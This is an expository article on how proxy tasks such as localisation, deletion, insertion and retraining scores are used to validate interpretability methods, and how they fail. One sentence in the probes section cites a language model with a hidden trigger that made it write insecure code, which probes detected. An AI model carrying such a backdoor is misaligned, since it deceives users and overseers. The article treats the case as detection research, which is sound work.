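# Proxy tasks as validation for interpretability methods, and how they fail

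## What a proxy task is and what it is meant to show

An interpretability method takes a trained machine-learning model and returns an explanation of its behaviour or internal workings, such as a coloured overlay on a photograph, a list of important words, or a label for one component of a neural network. Researchers want to know whether these explanations are right, but in most cases they have nothing to check them against. So they give the method a task with a score they can compute, and treat a good score as a sign that the explanations are right. This is called a proxy task because its score stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. However, a method can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model it is supposed to explain.

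### The methods in question

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. If a classifier labels a photograph "husky", the map might give high scores to the dog's face or to the snow. One common method computes how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel, but there are dozens of others. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method depends on a choice of assumptions, such as which "blank" input to compare the real one with. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

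The other methods look inside the network. As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from those numbers, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They usually score the probe by its accuracy on examples not used in training. Probes can be very accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a language model with a hidden trigger that made it write insecure code. Simple probes detected the trigger almost perfectly.

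Steering changes a model's activations rather than only reading them. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and researchers often take one to stand for a concept. Subtracting a model's average activation on candid replies from its average on flattering ones gives a candidate direction for flattery. Adding that direction to the activations while the model runs should make the replies more flattering, and the score is the size of that change.

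Activation patching means copying all or part of an activation from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes. In a simple example from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a language model is run on "the capital of France is" with an activation patched in from a run on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched component carries something that differs between the two prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether the component also carries information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

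A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. The units are called latents, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a single concept, such as a breed of dog. The standard scores measure how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations and how few latents it uses.

### Why the correct explanation is usually unknown

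Developers design the training process but not the computation it produces, which need not resemble anything a person would do. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers worked out the network's method only afterwards. Anyone who had graded explanations of the network against the add-and-carry method would have marked the correct one wrong.

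*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) compares testing an explanation with testing a classifier. Researchers can measure a classifier's error by comparing its predictions with the true labels. Doing the same for an explanation would require the true explanation, which only someone with perfect knowledge of the model could supply, and that person would not need the method. The same problem affects the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes the existing measures of whether that text matches the underlying computation as only proxies, because there is no gold standard to check them against. Sometimes researchers do know the right answer because they built it into the data or the network, but results on these planted features may not carry over to models without them.

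### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Most proxy tasks stand in for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers routinely conflate the two. Their clearest example is a text generator attached to a classifier and trained on explanations that people wrote. It will produce fluent, sensible reasons, but nothing ties them to the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, will mistake that explanation for the model's actual reasons.

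An explanation's usefulness is also separate from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes the way a model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a classifier's decisions. When the classifier is right, the system highlights random content words, and when it is wrong, the system highlights random punctuation. Users soon find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The highlights improve users' performance by helping them judge whether the classifier is right, but they don't explain how it decides. Conversely, a printout of every multiplication in a large network would be perfectly faithful but no use to anyone.

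Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that tests of faithfulness should not ask people to judge explanations or score explanations against labels that people supplied, because both methods measure plausibility. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, count persuasiveness to users as one part of an explanation's quality, alongside fidelity. But they also warn that pursuing user satisfaction can yield explanations that persuade people without interpreting the system.

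Even without human judgment involved, "matches what the model does" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word alone is enough for a classifier to call the review positive. An explanation that highlights "superb" is correct if the highlight means that this word is enough for the verdict, but wrong if it means that the verdict depends on this word, since "brilliant" alone would produce the same verdict. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that accepted formal measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders for this sort of reason. They argue that no measure is correct in general, and that how an explanation is used has to determine what it claims before a measure can test that claim.

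Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it must be wrong on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep disproving methods by counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by how closely they match real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the help of explanations, and the researcher checks whether the diagnoses improve. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, or see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation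 uses no human participants and instead computes a formal quantity, such as the number of features an explanation uses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim used the phrase "proxy tasks" only for functionally-grounded evaluation, but the simplified human experiments are proxies too, since picking the better of two explanations also stands in for something else. They wrote that formal proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure in question. They listed the question of which proxies suit which real applications as an open problem.

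The condition has had little effect. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of papers from 2014 to 2020, found that 58% evaluated their explanations quantitatively, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, and roughly 20% ran a user study. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched far more widely and found 128 human studies among 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. That total includes any paper that matched their keywords, so the percentage probably understates how often people who propose a method test it on users. By either count, validation relies mostly on formal scores. This is defensible for faithfulness, which people cannot judge by eye, but it leaves claims of usefulness mostly untested.

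Formal scores are also attractive because a method can optimise them directly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that the same proxy metric often serves as both the objective a method maximises and the measure of its success. They want researchers to test methods on narrowly specified real problems as well, and this is the argument for practical tasks.

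### The argument from a good score

Papers rarely spell out how a good score is supposed to support a claim of faithfulness. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The method scores well on the task.
2. A faithful method would score well.
3. An unfaithful method would not.
4. So the method is probably faithful.

The experiment establishes only that the method scored well on the proxy task. The claim that a faithful method would score well usually comes from the design of the task and is often reasonable. The claim that an unfaithful method would score badly tends to get no attention, even though the argument depends mostly on it.

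A small calculation shows how much. Treat "faithful" as shorthand for "faithful enough for the purpose", and suppose the odds before the test are even. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a pass:

odds after = odds before × P(pass if faithful) ÷ P(pass if unfaithful)

Suppose faithful methods pass a proxy task 90% of the time and unfaithful ones pass 80% of the time. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, so a pass moves even odds that a method is faithful to 1.125 to 1, which raises the probability only from 50% to about 53%. If faithful methods still pass 90% of the time but unfaithful ones pass only 10%, the ratio is 9 and a pass raises the probability to 90%.

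| Faithful methods pass | Unfaithful methods pass | Probability of faithfulness after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

Passing the harsh test in the bottom row, which half of all faithful methods fail, is much stronger evidence that a method is faithful than passing the lenient test in the top row. The lenient test is better at catching bad methods than at certifying good ones, because failing it cuts the probability that a method is faithful from 50% to 33%. A method would have to pass about nineteen independent lenient tests to match the evidence from passing a single test with a ratio of 9. The tests are unlikely to be independent, since a method that passes one for the wrong reason may well pass the next for the same reason.

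A randomised baseline can help show how often unfaithful methods pass a proxy task. Researchers run the same analysis with the model, the labels or key parts of the method replaced by random values, and see what score results. Barez and colleagues complain that many proposed methods lack adequate comparisons of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found "significant" responses to photographs of people in the brain of a dead salmon. It collects similar cases in which saliency maps, probes, SAEs and causal analyses produced plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. In its own demonstration, a probe on a random, untrained language model could tell positive from negative film reviews with nontrivial accuracy.

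In that last result, the probe correctly detected sentiment information, some of which survives being passed through random weights. But it would be wrong to infer that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

### Four routes to a high score without faithfulness

The answer key may describe the data, or what people expect, rather than the model. Chen and colleagues discuss an object detector that reports a tennis racket whenever an image contains a person, because the two tend to appear together. The person is a spurious feature, an input property that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. If we score saliency maps by their overlap with the racket's outline, a map that marks the racket scores well even though the detector ignored the racket, and a faithful map scores poorly because it marks the person. Such a key therefore also undermines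 the assumption that faithful methods score well. If faithful methods passed 30% of the time and unfaithful ones 80%, a pass would lower the probability that a method is faithful from 50% to 27%.

Sometimes the input or the scoring tool alone can produce a good score. A procedure that traced the edges in a photograph would outline the dog without using the classifier. And a probe with enough capacity and training data can learn the property from whatever traces of it remain in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues note that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures only how much information about the concept is present. It doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

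Many tests interfere with the model, which can change the system they are testing. Blanking out pixels creates images unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the model's confidence may reflect the strangeness of the image more than the importance of the pixels. Patching an activation can switch on a pathway the model does not normally use, which makes the patched component look responsible for behaviour it does not ordinarily produce. Removing a component can make it look less important than it is, because other parts of the network may compensate. With SAEs, the researcher studies a substitute for the model, which Barez and colleagues warn may contain features and circuits that the original lacks.

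Finally, the score may be too noisy, or too close to its ceiling, to rank methods. A common score for activation patching divides the change the patch causes by the difference between the two runs. If the runs differ by only 0.02 and the patch moves the output by 0.05, the "fraction recovered" is 2.5, and a few such cases can dominate an average over many prompts. Near the ceiling, two methods might score 97% and 98% on separate samples of 200 items, a gap smaller than its own standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. More data would fix that, but it would not help with a problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats as deeper, where two incompatible explanations of the same network both score near the top. Telling them apart requires an experiment for which they predict different results.

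## Segmentation and localisation scores for saliency maps

Many image datasets include a hand-drawn box or outline around each object. If a classifier labels a photograph "cow", researchers can score the saliency map by how well it matches the outline of the cow. This check is easy to run because it needs no further experiment on the classifier, but as the tennis racket example showed, it can give a high score to a map that highlights something the classifier ignored.

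### How to score a map against an outline

One approach turns the map into a mask. The researcher picks a threshold, marks every pixel above it, and compares the marked pixels M with the object's pixels G. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one of them:

IoU = |M ∩ G| ÷ |M ∪ G|

A perfect match scores 1 and a map that misses the object entirely scores 0. There is no standard threshold; some papers use the map's mean value and others use half its maximum. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) selects the map's highest-scoring pixels, equal in number to the object's pixels, and reports the fraction that lie inside the object.

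The pointing game avoids the threshold. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, took the single highest point on the map and counted a hit if it lay on an object of the right class:

accuracy = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

They computed this for each class and averaged the results. They allowed a 15-pixel margin around the object because one of the methods they compared produced maps only 7 cells across.

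Since the pointing game ignores everything except the peak, *Score-CAM* (2019) proposed an energy-based version, which measures how much of the map's total value falls inside the box:

energy score = sum of map values inside the box ÷ sum of all map values

A uniform map's energy score equals the fraction of the image that the box covers, so high scores are easier to get on large objects. *Score-CAM* left out images where the object fills more than half the frame. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, instead divide the energy score by the object's share of the image. They call the result lift, and a uniform map has a lift of 1.

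These scores can rank the same methods differently. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their own method, one of which subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it. On one network, this contrastive version scored 85.1% on the pointing game and the plain version scored 79.3%. In a separate test of drawing a box around the main object, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of images and the plain version on 38.7%. The contrastive version tends to highlight the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to point to the object but not to draw a box around it.

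For vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, the usual test comes from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020). It uses 4,276 images with outlined objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and has three metrics. Pixel accuracy is the fraction of pixels that the map, thresholded at its mean, correctly sorts into object and background. Mean IoU is an average of the overlap score above. Mean average precision uses the map's raw values, so it needs no threshold. The paper's method reached 79.7% pixel accuracy and 62.0% mean IoU. Grad-CAM, a popular method that weights a layer's activations by their gradients, reached 64.4% and 40.8%.

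### A cow on grass

Imagine a 100-pixel image in which a cow fills 30 pixels. The classifier has learned that cows stand in fields, and it relies on a patch of 20 pixels of grass. Here is how four possible maps would score, if each marks its region evenly and nothing else:

| The map marks | IoU | Energy score | Pointing game | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cow (30 pixels) | 1.0 | 1.0 | hit | 100% |
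| The grass patch (20 pixels) | 0 | 0 | miss | 50% |
| The cow's head (6 pixels) | 0.2 | 1.0 | hit | 76% |
| The whole image (100 pixels) | 0.3 | 0.3 | hit 30% of the time | 30% |

The cow map gets a perfect result on all four scores, and the grass map does badly on all of them. Suppose the classifier is 95% confident that the image shows a cow. Blanking out the cow lowers its confidence only to 94%, whereas blanking out the grass patch lowers it to 10%. The grass map is therefore the faithful one, but all four scores rank the cow map higher. On pixel accuracy, even a map that marks nothing would score 70%, compared with 50% for the grass map.

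In the reverse case, a second classifier does use the whole cow, so blanking out the cow destroys its confidence and blanking out the grass has no effect. The cow map is faithful to this classifier and scores 1.0. It also scored 1.0 for the first classifier, because the image, the outline and the map are the same in both cases. The high score is correct for the second classifier only because that classifier happens to use the object.

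A third classifier might recognise cows by their heads. The faithful map then marks 6 pixels and gets an IoU of 0.2, which is worse than marking the whole image. The pointing game and the energy score handle this case correctly, so they are better when a model may use only part of an object, but they do not help when the model relies on the grass.

A good localisation score supports faithfulness only if there is separate reason to think the classifier uses the object and not its surroundings.

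Real classifiers seem to use context. Zhang and colleagues show a map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet. They list it as a failure in which the network's attention "falsely focuses on the faucet", although they also note that faucets and sinks often appear together. If the network had learned to detect sinks by their faucets, the map was accurate and the pointing game wrongly counted it as a miss. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, found a similar case with trains, where every method they compared marked the tracks as well. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they concluded that the classifier had learned to use the tracks and that the maps were useful for exposing this.

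### High scores without a model

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a saliency map can score well on localisation just by highlighting the centre. Zhang and colleagues scored 69.5% on a standard dataset by pointing at the centre of every image, without using a network. One of the real methods they tested scored 68.1%. On a harder subset, where the object is small and something of another class is present, pointing at the centre scored 42.6%. *READ* (2026) found the same problem in video. On 300 clips with annotated boxes, a fixed central map localised the hands and objects well, even though the map depends on neither the clip nor the model.

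Stalder and colleagues included similar controls. On their first dataset, a mask covering the entire image had an IoU of 33.7%, against 28.8% for Grad-CAM, and beat three of the six methods. An empty mask beat three of the six on pixel accuracy. On a second dataset, with a different classifier, the full mask had a higher IoU than the paper's own method, 29.6% against 27.4%.

One of the baselines in Chefer and colleagues' results, attention rollout, multiplies a transformer's attention weights between image patches, layer by layer. It produces the same map for an image whichever class is being explained, so it can't explain why the model preferred "dog" to "cat". It still reached a mean IoU of 55.4%, well above Grad-CAM, whose maps do depend on the class.

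### Why researchers use the scores anyway

The usual defence of localisation scores is that most classifiers rely on the object most of the time. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) calls it reasonable to expect a dependable map to overlap with the target. That may well be true on average, but the methods in that paper had energy scores between 47.8% and 52.4%, and it is hard to see how such a rough expectation could justify ranking methods whose scores are so close.

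Stalder and colleagues argue that several segmentation metrics together allow a "standardized assessment" of saliency maps. They concede that a good map should sometimes cover only part of the object, such as a face instead of a whole body, and that methods differ in what they try to show. Using the same metrics does make results comparable across papers, but IoU favours methods that produce large masks, as they also acknowledge.

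Chefer and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear whether a map should contain all of an object's pixels, which makes a better impression on people and helps with later tasks, or only the few locations that drive the prediction. They set the question aside and aim to do well on the field's accepted benchmarks.

Some researchers want the outlines for their own sake. Drawing them by hand is expensive, so weakly supervised segmentation tries to extract them from a network trained only on image-level labels. Zhang and colleagues had a similar goal and used their maps to find the part of a photograph that a phrase refers to. In this setting, IoU directly measures what the user wants, so it is not a proxy. It becomes a problem when it is used as evidence about interpretability. *IA-RED²* (2021) compares interpretability methods with a weakly supervised segmentation test and finds that Grad-CAM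 does poorly on a vision transformer. The paper suggests that methods designed for older networks may transfer badly. That could be right, but Grad-CAM would also score poorly if the model relied on small parts of objects.

### Tiling images into a grid

A partial repair is to control where the evidence can be. Researchers tile images of different classes into a grid, ask for a map of one class, and check whether the map picks out the right tile. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, give the score for tile i as:

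L(i) = positive attribution in tile i ÷ positive attribution in the whole grid

In an n × n grid, a uniform map scores 1/n², or 0.25 for four tiles. The cow's tile includes the field around it, so the cow map and the grass map would both score 1.0. The faithful map no longer scores lower than the unfaithful one, but the test does not distinguish between them.

The grid score also depends on the other tiles containing no evidence for the class in question. To make this more likely, Rao and colleagues used only images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. But they show a grid with two kinds of dog in opposite corners, where features of one dog influenced the network's score for the other. A map for one dog's class that also marks the other dog might then be faithful but would still lose points.

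In the DiFull setting, each tile passes through the network separately and has its own classification output. Nothing outside the tile can affect that output, so any attribution elsewhere is wrong. One version of the test puts the same class in two opposite corners of the grid. Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grid, but it averages gradients over the whole grid, so here it marked both copies when only one could have affected the output.

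Methods based on raw gradients scored almost perfectly on DiFull, but the gradient for a disconnected tile is zero by construction. On the ordinary grid, when traced back to the input pixels, the same methods put positive attribution outside the correct tile nearly as often as inside it. A good DiFull score rules out one kind of error, but Rao and colleagues say that DiFull cannot judge attributions within the correct tile. It also requires altering the network, which they admit makes the setting artificial. Benchmarks that paste objects into scenes try to address the same problem by controlling where the evidence appears in the image.

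Rao and colleagues' experiments also cast doubt on older rankings. Researchers normally apply Grad-CAM to the last layers of a network, and gradient methods to the whole network down to the pixels, which is much harder. When Rao and colleagues compared the methods at the same layer, much of the gap disappeared. On one network, a gradient method overtook Grad-CAM after they smoothed its maps with a blur wider than a single tile.

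### How papers report localisation now

Recent papers still present localisation as a headline result. The abstract of *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that one of its new methods beats all baselines at localisation on a vision transformer, and the paper uses localisation scores to choose a configuration of the method. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses the ImageNet segmentation test as a cross-check. It trains a system to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion curves, which track the model's output as pixels are removed or restored, then uses the segmentation test to check that the maps are not an artefact of that training. This check is sensible because the system never trained on object outlines, but it shows only that the maps follow objects, which does not establish that the classifier does too.

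*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports IoU, pixel accuracy and pixel F1 (which balances false alarms against missed pixels) on six architectures. Its method leads clearly on IoU and F1 but less so on pixel accuracy, which the paper attributes to a known weakness of that measure. In the cow example, even an empty map gets 70% pixel accuracy.

Some medical papers are more careful about what the scores mean. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) rightly calls overlap with a mask a measure of plausibility, and notes that a classifier may use information outside the mask. As a reference, it takes an existing map and sets everything outside the mask to zero, which removes all "false" attributions without revealing anything new about the model.

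Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested the link between localisation and faithfulness directly. They trained a classifier on 3,064 brain scans with three types of tumour, and then trained another with an extra objective that encourages Grad-CAM maps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The second classifier's maps hit the tumour in 36.0% of cases, up from 27.2%, and the share of the map inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Three measures of faithfulness showed no consistent gain:

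| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra objective | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | better |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | worse |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | same |

The changes in insertion and deletion scores are smaller than the variation between the study's five data splits, so the result is weak evidence that faithfulness stayed the same, but better evidence that localisation can improve a lot without a matching improvement in faithfulness. The tumour outline was also a doubtful standard for judging the maps, because earlier work had shown that cues outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain the scan shows, predict the tumour type in this dataset.

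In November 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues wrote explicitly that annotations are only a proxy. Their method combines maps from a coarse layer and a finer one. On brain scans, it pointed to the tumour in 43.3% of cases, compared with 25.4% for the best competitor overall. Another competitor pointed to the tumour in 30.7% of cases, but its maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's final layer, so they apparently depended more on the image than on the model.

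Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that the method's median lift was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas, although the two types of tumour were of similar size in the scans. Meningiomas have sharp edges, so the useful evidence probably lies inside the outline. Gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling and displacement beyond the outline. If the classifier uses those signs, a faithful map would extend past the outline and score lower. This explanation is plausible, but they did not check it by blanking out the surrounding tissue. Blurry tumour edges might also make the outlines less reliable.

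Low scores can also result from a saliency map's low resolution. Pituitary tumours covered only 1.4% of the image on average, less than one cell of the 8 × 8 grid in the network's last layer. A map that coarse is unlikely to peak on the tumour, and one method's maps did so in only 0.7% of cases. Adding the finer layer raised the new method's hit rate on these tumours from 7.3% to 27.7%.

The same paper also shows that the choice of score can change which method ranks higher. On ordinary photographs, where the objects filled 44% of the image on average, the new method had the best pointing score (94.7%) but an IoU of only 26.1%, compared with 42.8% for an older method with more diffuse maps.

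### Explaining a segmentation model

All of these tests compare an outline with the saliency map of a classifier, which outputs a label. Explaining a segmentation model is a different task, because the model outputs a mask and the explanation must identify which parts of the image led to that mask. A saliency map could match the mask perfectly without showing this, since the model may have labelled some pixels "train" because of the rails beneath them.

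Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, therefore start from the model's own predictions. They average the probability that the model gives to a class across the pixels of a region, then measure how far this average falls when they cover the 20% of those pixels that the map ranks highest. In their benchmark a human-drawn mask defines the region, but they are still explaining the model's output.

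They also cover the highest-ranked pixels outside the region and count any resulting change in confidence against the map as "leakage". This has the same problem as the cow and grass example. If the model uses the rails to recognise the train, a faithful map will rank the rails highly. Covering them will then lower the model's confidence, which worsens the map's leakage score.

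## Deletion, insertion and retraining scores

A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an input a model relies on, so an obvious test is to alter the marked parts and see whether the output changes. In the cow example, such a test would favour the grass map, which every localisation score ranked below the cow map. These tests need no human annotation, and researchers often call the resulting scores faithfulness metrics. The scores are still proxies, because they measure how the model responds to damaged inputs, while the map is meant to explain its response to the intact input.

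### How the scores work

Deletion starts from the original image and removes pixels a few percent at a time, starting with the most salient, usually by setting them to black or to an average colour. The score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A good map makes confidence drop sharply early on, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better.

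Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined a close relative of deletion, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For one image and L removal steps:

AOPC = [(f₀ − f₁) + (f₀ − f₂) + … + (f₀ − f_L)] ÷ (L + 1)

Here f₀ is the model's confidence on the original image and f₁, f₂ and so on are its confidence after each step. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.2, the AOPC is (0.4 + 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 0.37. Researchers average this over all images, and a higher average is better.

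For text, the explanation is often a set R of important words. Two scores then use s, the probability of the predicted class:

comprehensiveness = s(full text) − s(text without R)

sufficiency = s(full text) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depends on the chosen words. Low sufficiency means those words are nearly enough by themselves to produce the prediction, so a lower score is better, despite the name.

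Infidelity uses the attribution values as well as their order. If φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change subtracted from the input x, the attributions predict that the output will fall by φ·I (each attribution times the change in its feature, added up). Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

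### Three metrics with three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues show with a constructed example that these metrics can disagree completely. In a version rescaled to probabilities and applied to words, a classifier assigns a probability of 1.00 to its predicted label for a four-word text. Deleting only the first word lowers this probability by 0.60, only the second by 0.15, only the third by 0.10, and only the fourth by 0.05. If only two words remain, the probability is 0.05 for words 1 and 2, 0.35 for words 2 and 3, 0.30 for words 3 and 4, and 0.25 for words 1 and 4.

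| Explanation | Attributions for words 1 to 4 | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Explanation A gives the exact effect of deleting each word, so its infidelity is zero when each random change deletes one word. But its top two words are almost useless without the others. B scores better than C on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness.

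The two scores disagree because the words interact. The first word matters a great deal when the other three are present, but adds only 0.05 when the second is the only other word. If each word contributed a fixed amount, which is rarely true in neural networks, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always rank two sets of the same size the same way.

### Inputs the model never saw

All of these scores depend on the assumption that removing a feature only takes information away, but the model may also react to how unusual the damaged input is.

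Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the images had survived, but the original network could not use it in that form. Comparing each saliency map with a random one helps only if deleting pixels according to either map makes the images equally unlike the training data.

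To measure how far this distorts the rankings, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand. The network counts the pixels of preset colours and outputs the colour with the most. Every pixel in the coloured patches has equal weight, so the correct saliency map is known. They also built a second version that imitates the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. In this version, any other colour activates extra channels with random connections to the counting stage.

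One study ranked attribution methods by their agreement with the correct map, ranked them again using each metric, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. One of the metrics, Sensitivity-N, removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the sum of their attributions correlates with the change in output.

| Metric | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts to unfamiliar colours |
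|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

In the erratic network, the insertion ranking was essentially unrelated to the correct one. But its rank correlation with the correct ranking was only 0.42 even in the well-behaved network, so strange inputs are not insertion's only problem. The exact figures probably don't apply to other models, because random wiring only crudely imitates how a trained network fails, and a rank correlation over a short list of methods is imprecise.

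### Retraining after removal

A network can lose accuracy on images with deleted pixels simply because it was not trained on such images. Hooker and colleagues address this with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The further accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores.

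An initial test of retraining used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. It used the worst possible ranking, with all 12 uninformative features at the top. Accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

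On three large datasets of real images, with five networks for each condition, three widely used methods (plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) were no better than choosing pixels at random. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image, clearly beat random choice.

ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the maps, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. The argument is weaker when accuracy does not drop. Suppose the original classifier recognises cows by the grass, and a faithful map marks the grass. Once the grass is removed from every image, the new network learns to recognise the cow's body instead. Accuracy barely changes, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues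 remove pixels in stages partly so that a sudden drop will reveal such redundancy. This can show that two features carry the same information, but not which one the original model used.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally accurate models and complete in ordering all the features. Equally accurate models may rely on different correlated features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from model to model. A computer proof checker has verified the theorem. The result suggests that retrained networks are a poor guide to which of several correlated features one particular network uses.

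ROAR also seems to favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced a method that scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ROAR when tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth maps, so they smoothed their own, and the gap closed. Smoothing a map adds no information about the network. The score probably improved because a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but cannot guess a solid patch this way.

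### More natural replacements

The other repair makes the damaged images less artificial without retraining the model. Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD ("remove and debias") in 2022. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which avoids sharp-edged grey patches. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the bias towards blurry maps persists in ROAD.

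Deletion test results depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images. The ranking of the methods changed substantially when they repeated the deletion test with different replacements, including constant colours, noise, shuffled pixels and local averages.

They also prove that the problem arises in linear models, which multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 2, and another has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1. Setting the first to zero lowers the output by 0.2, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.9. But adding the same amount of noise to either pixel changes the output twice as much for the first as for the second. Zero replacement therefore favours methods that multiply the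 gradient by the input, while added noise favours methods that use the gradient alone. The researcher's choice of replacement can decide which method wins, even though the model is completely transparent.

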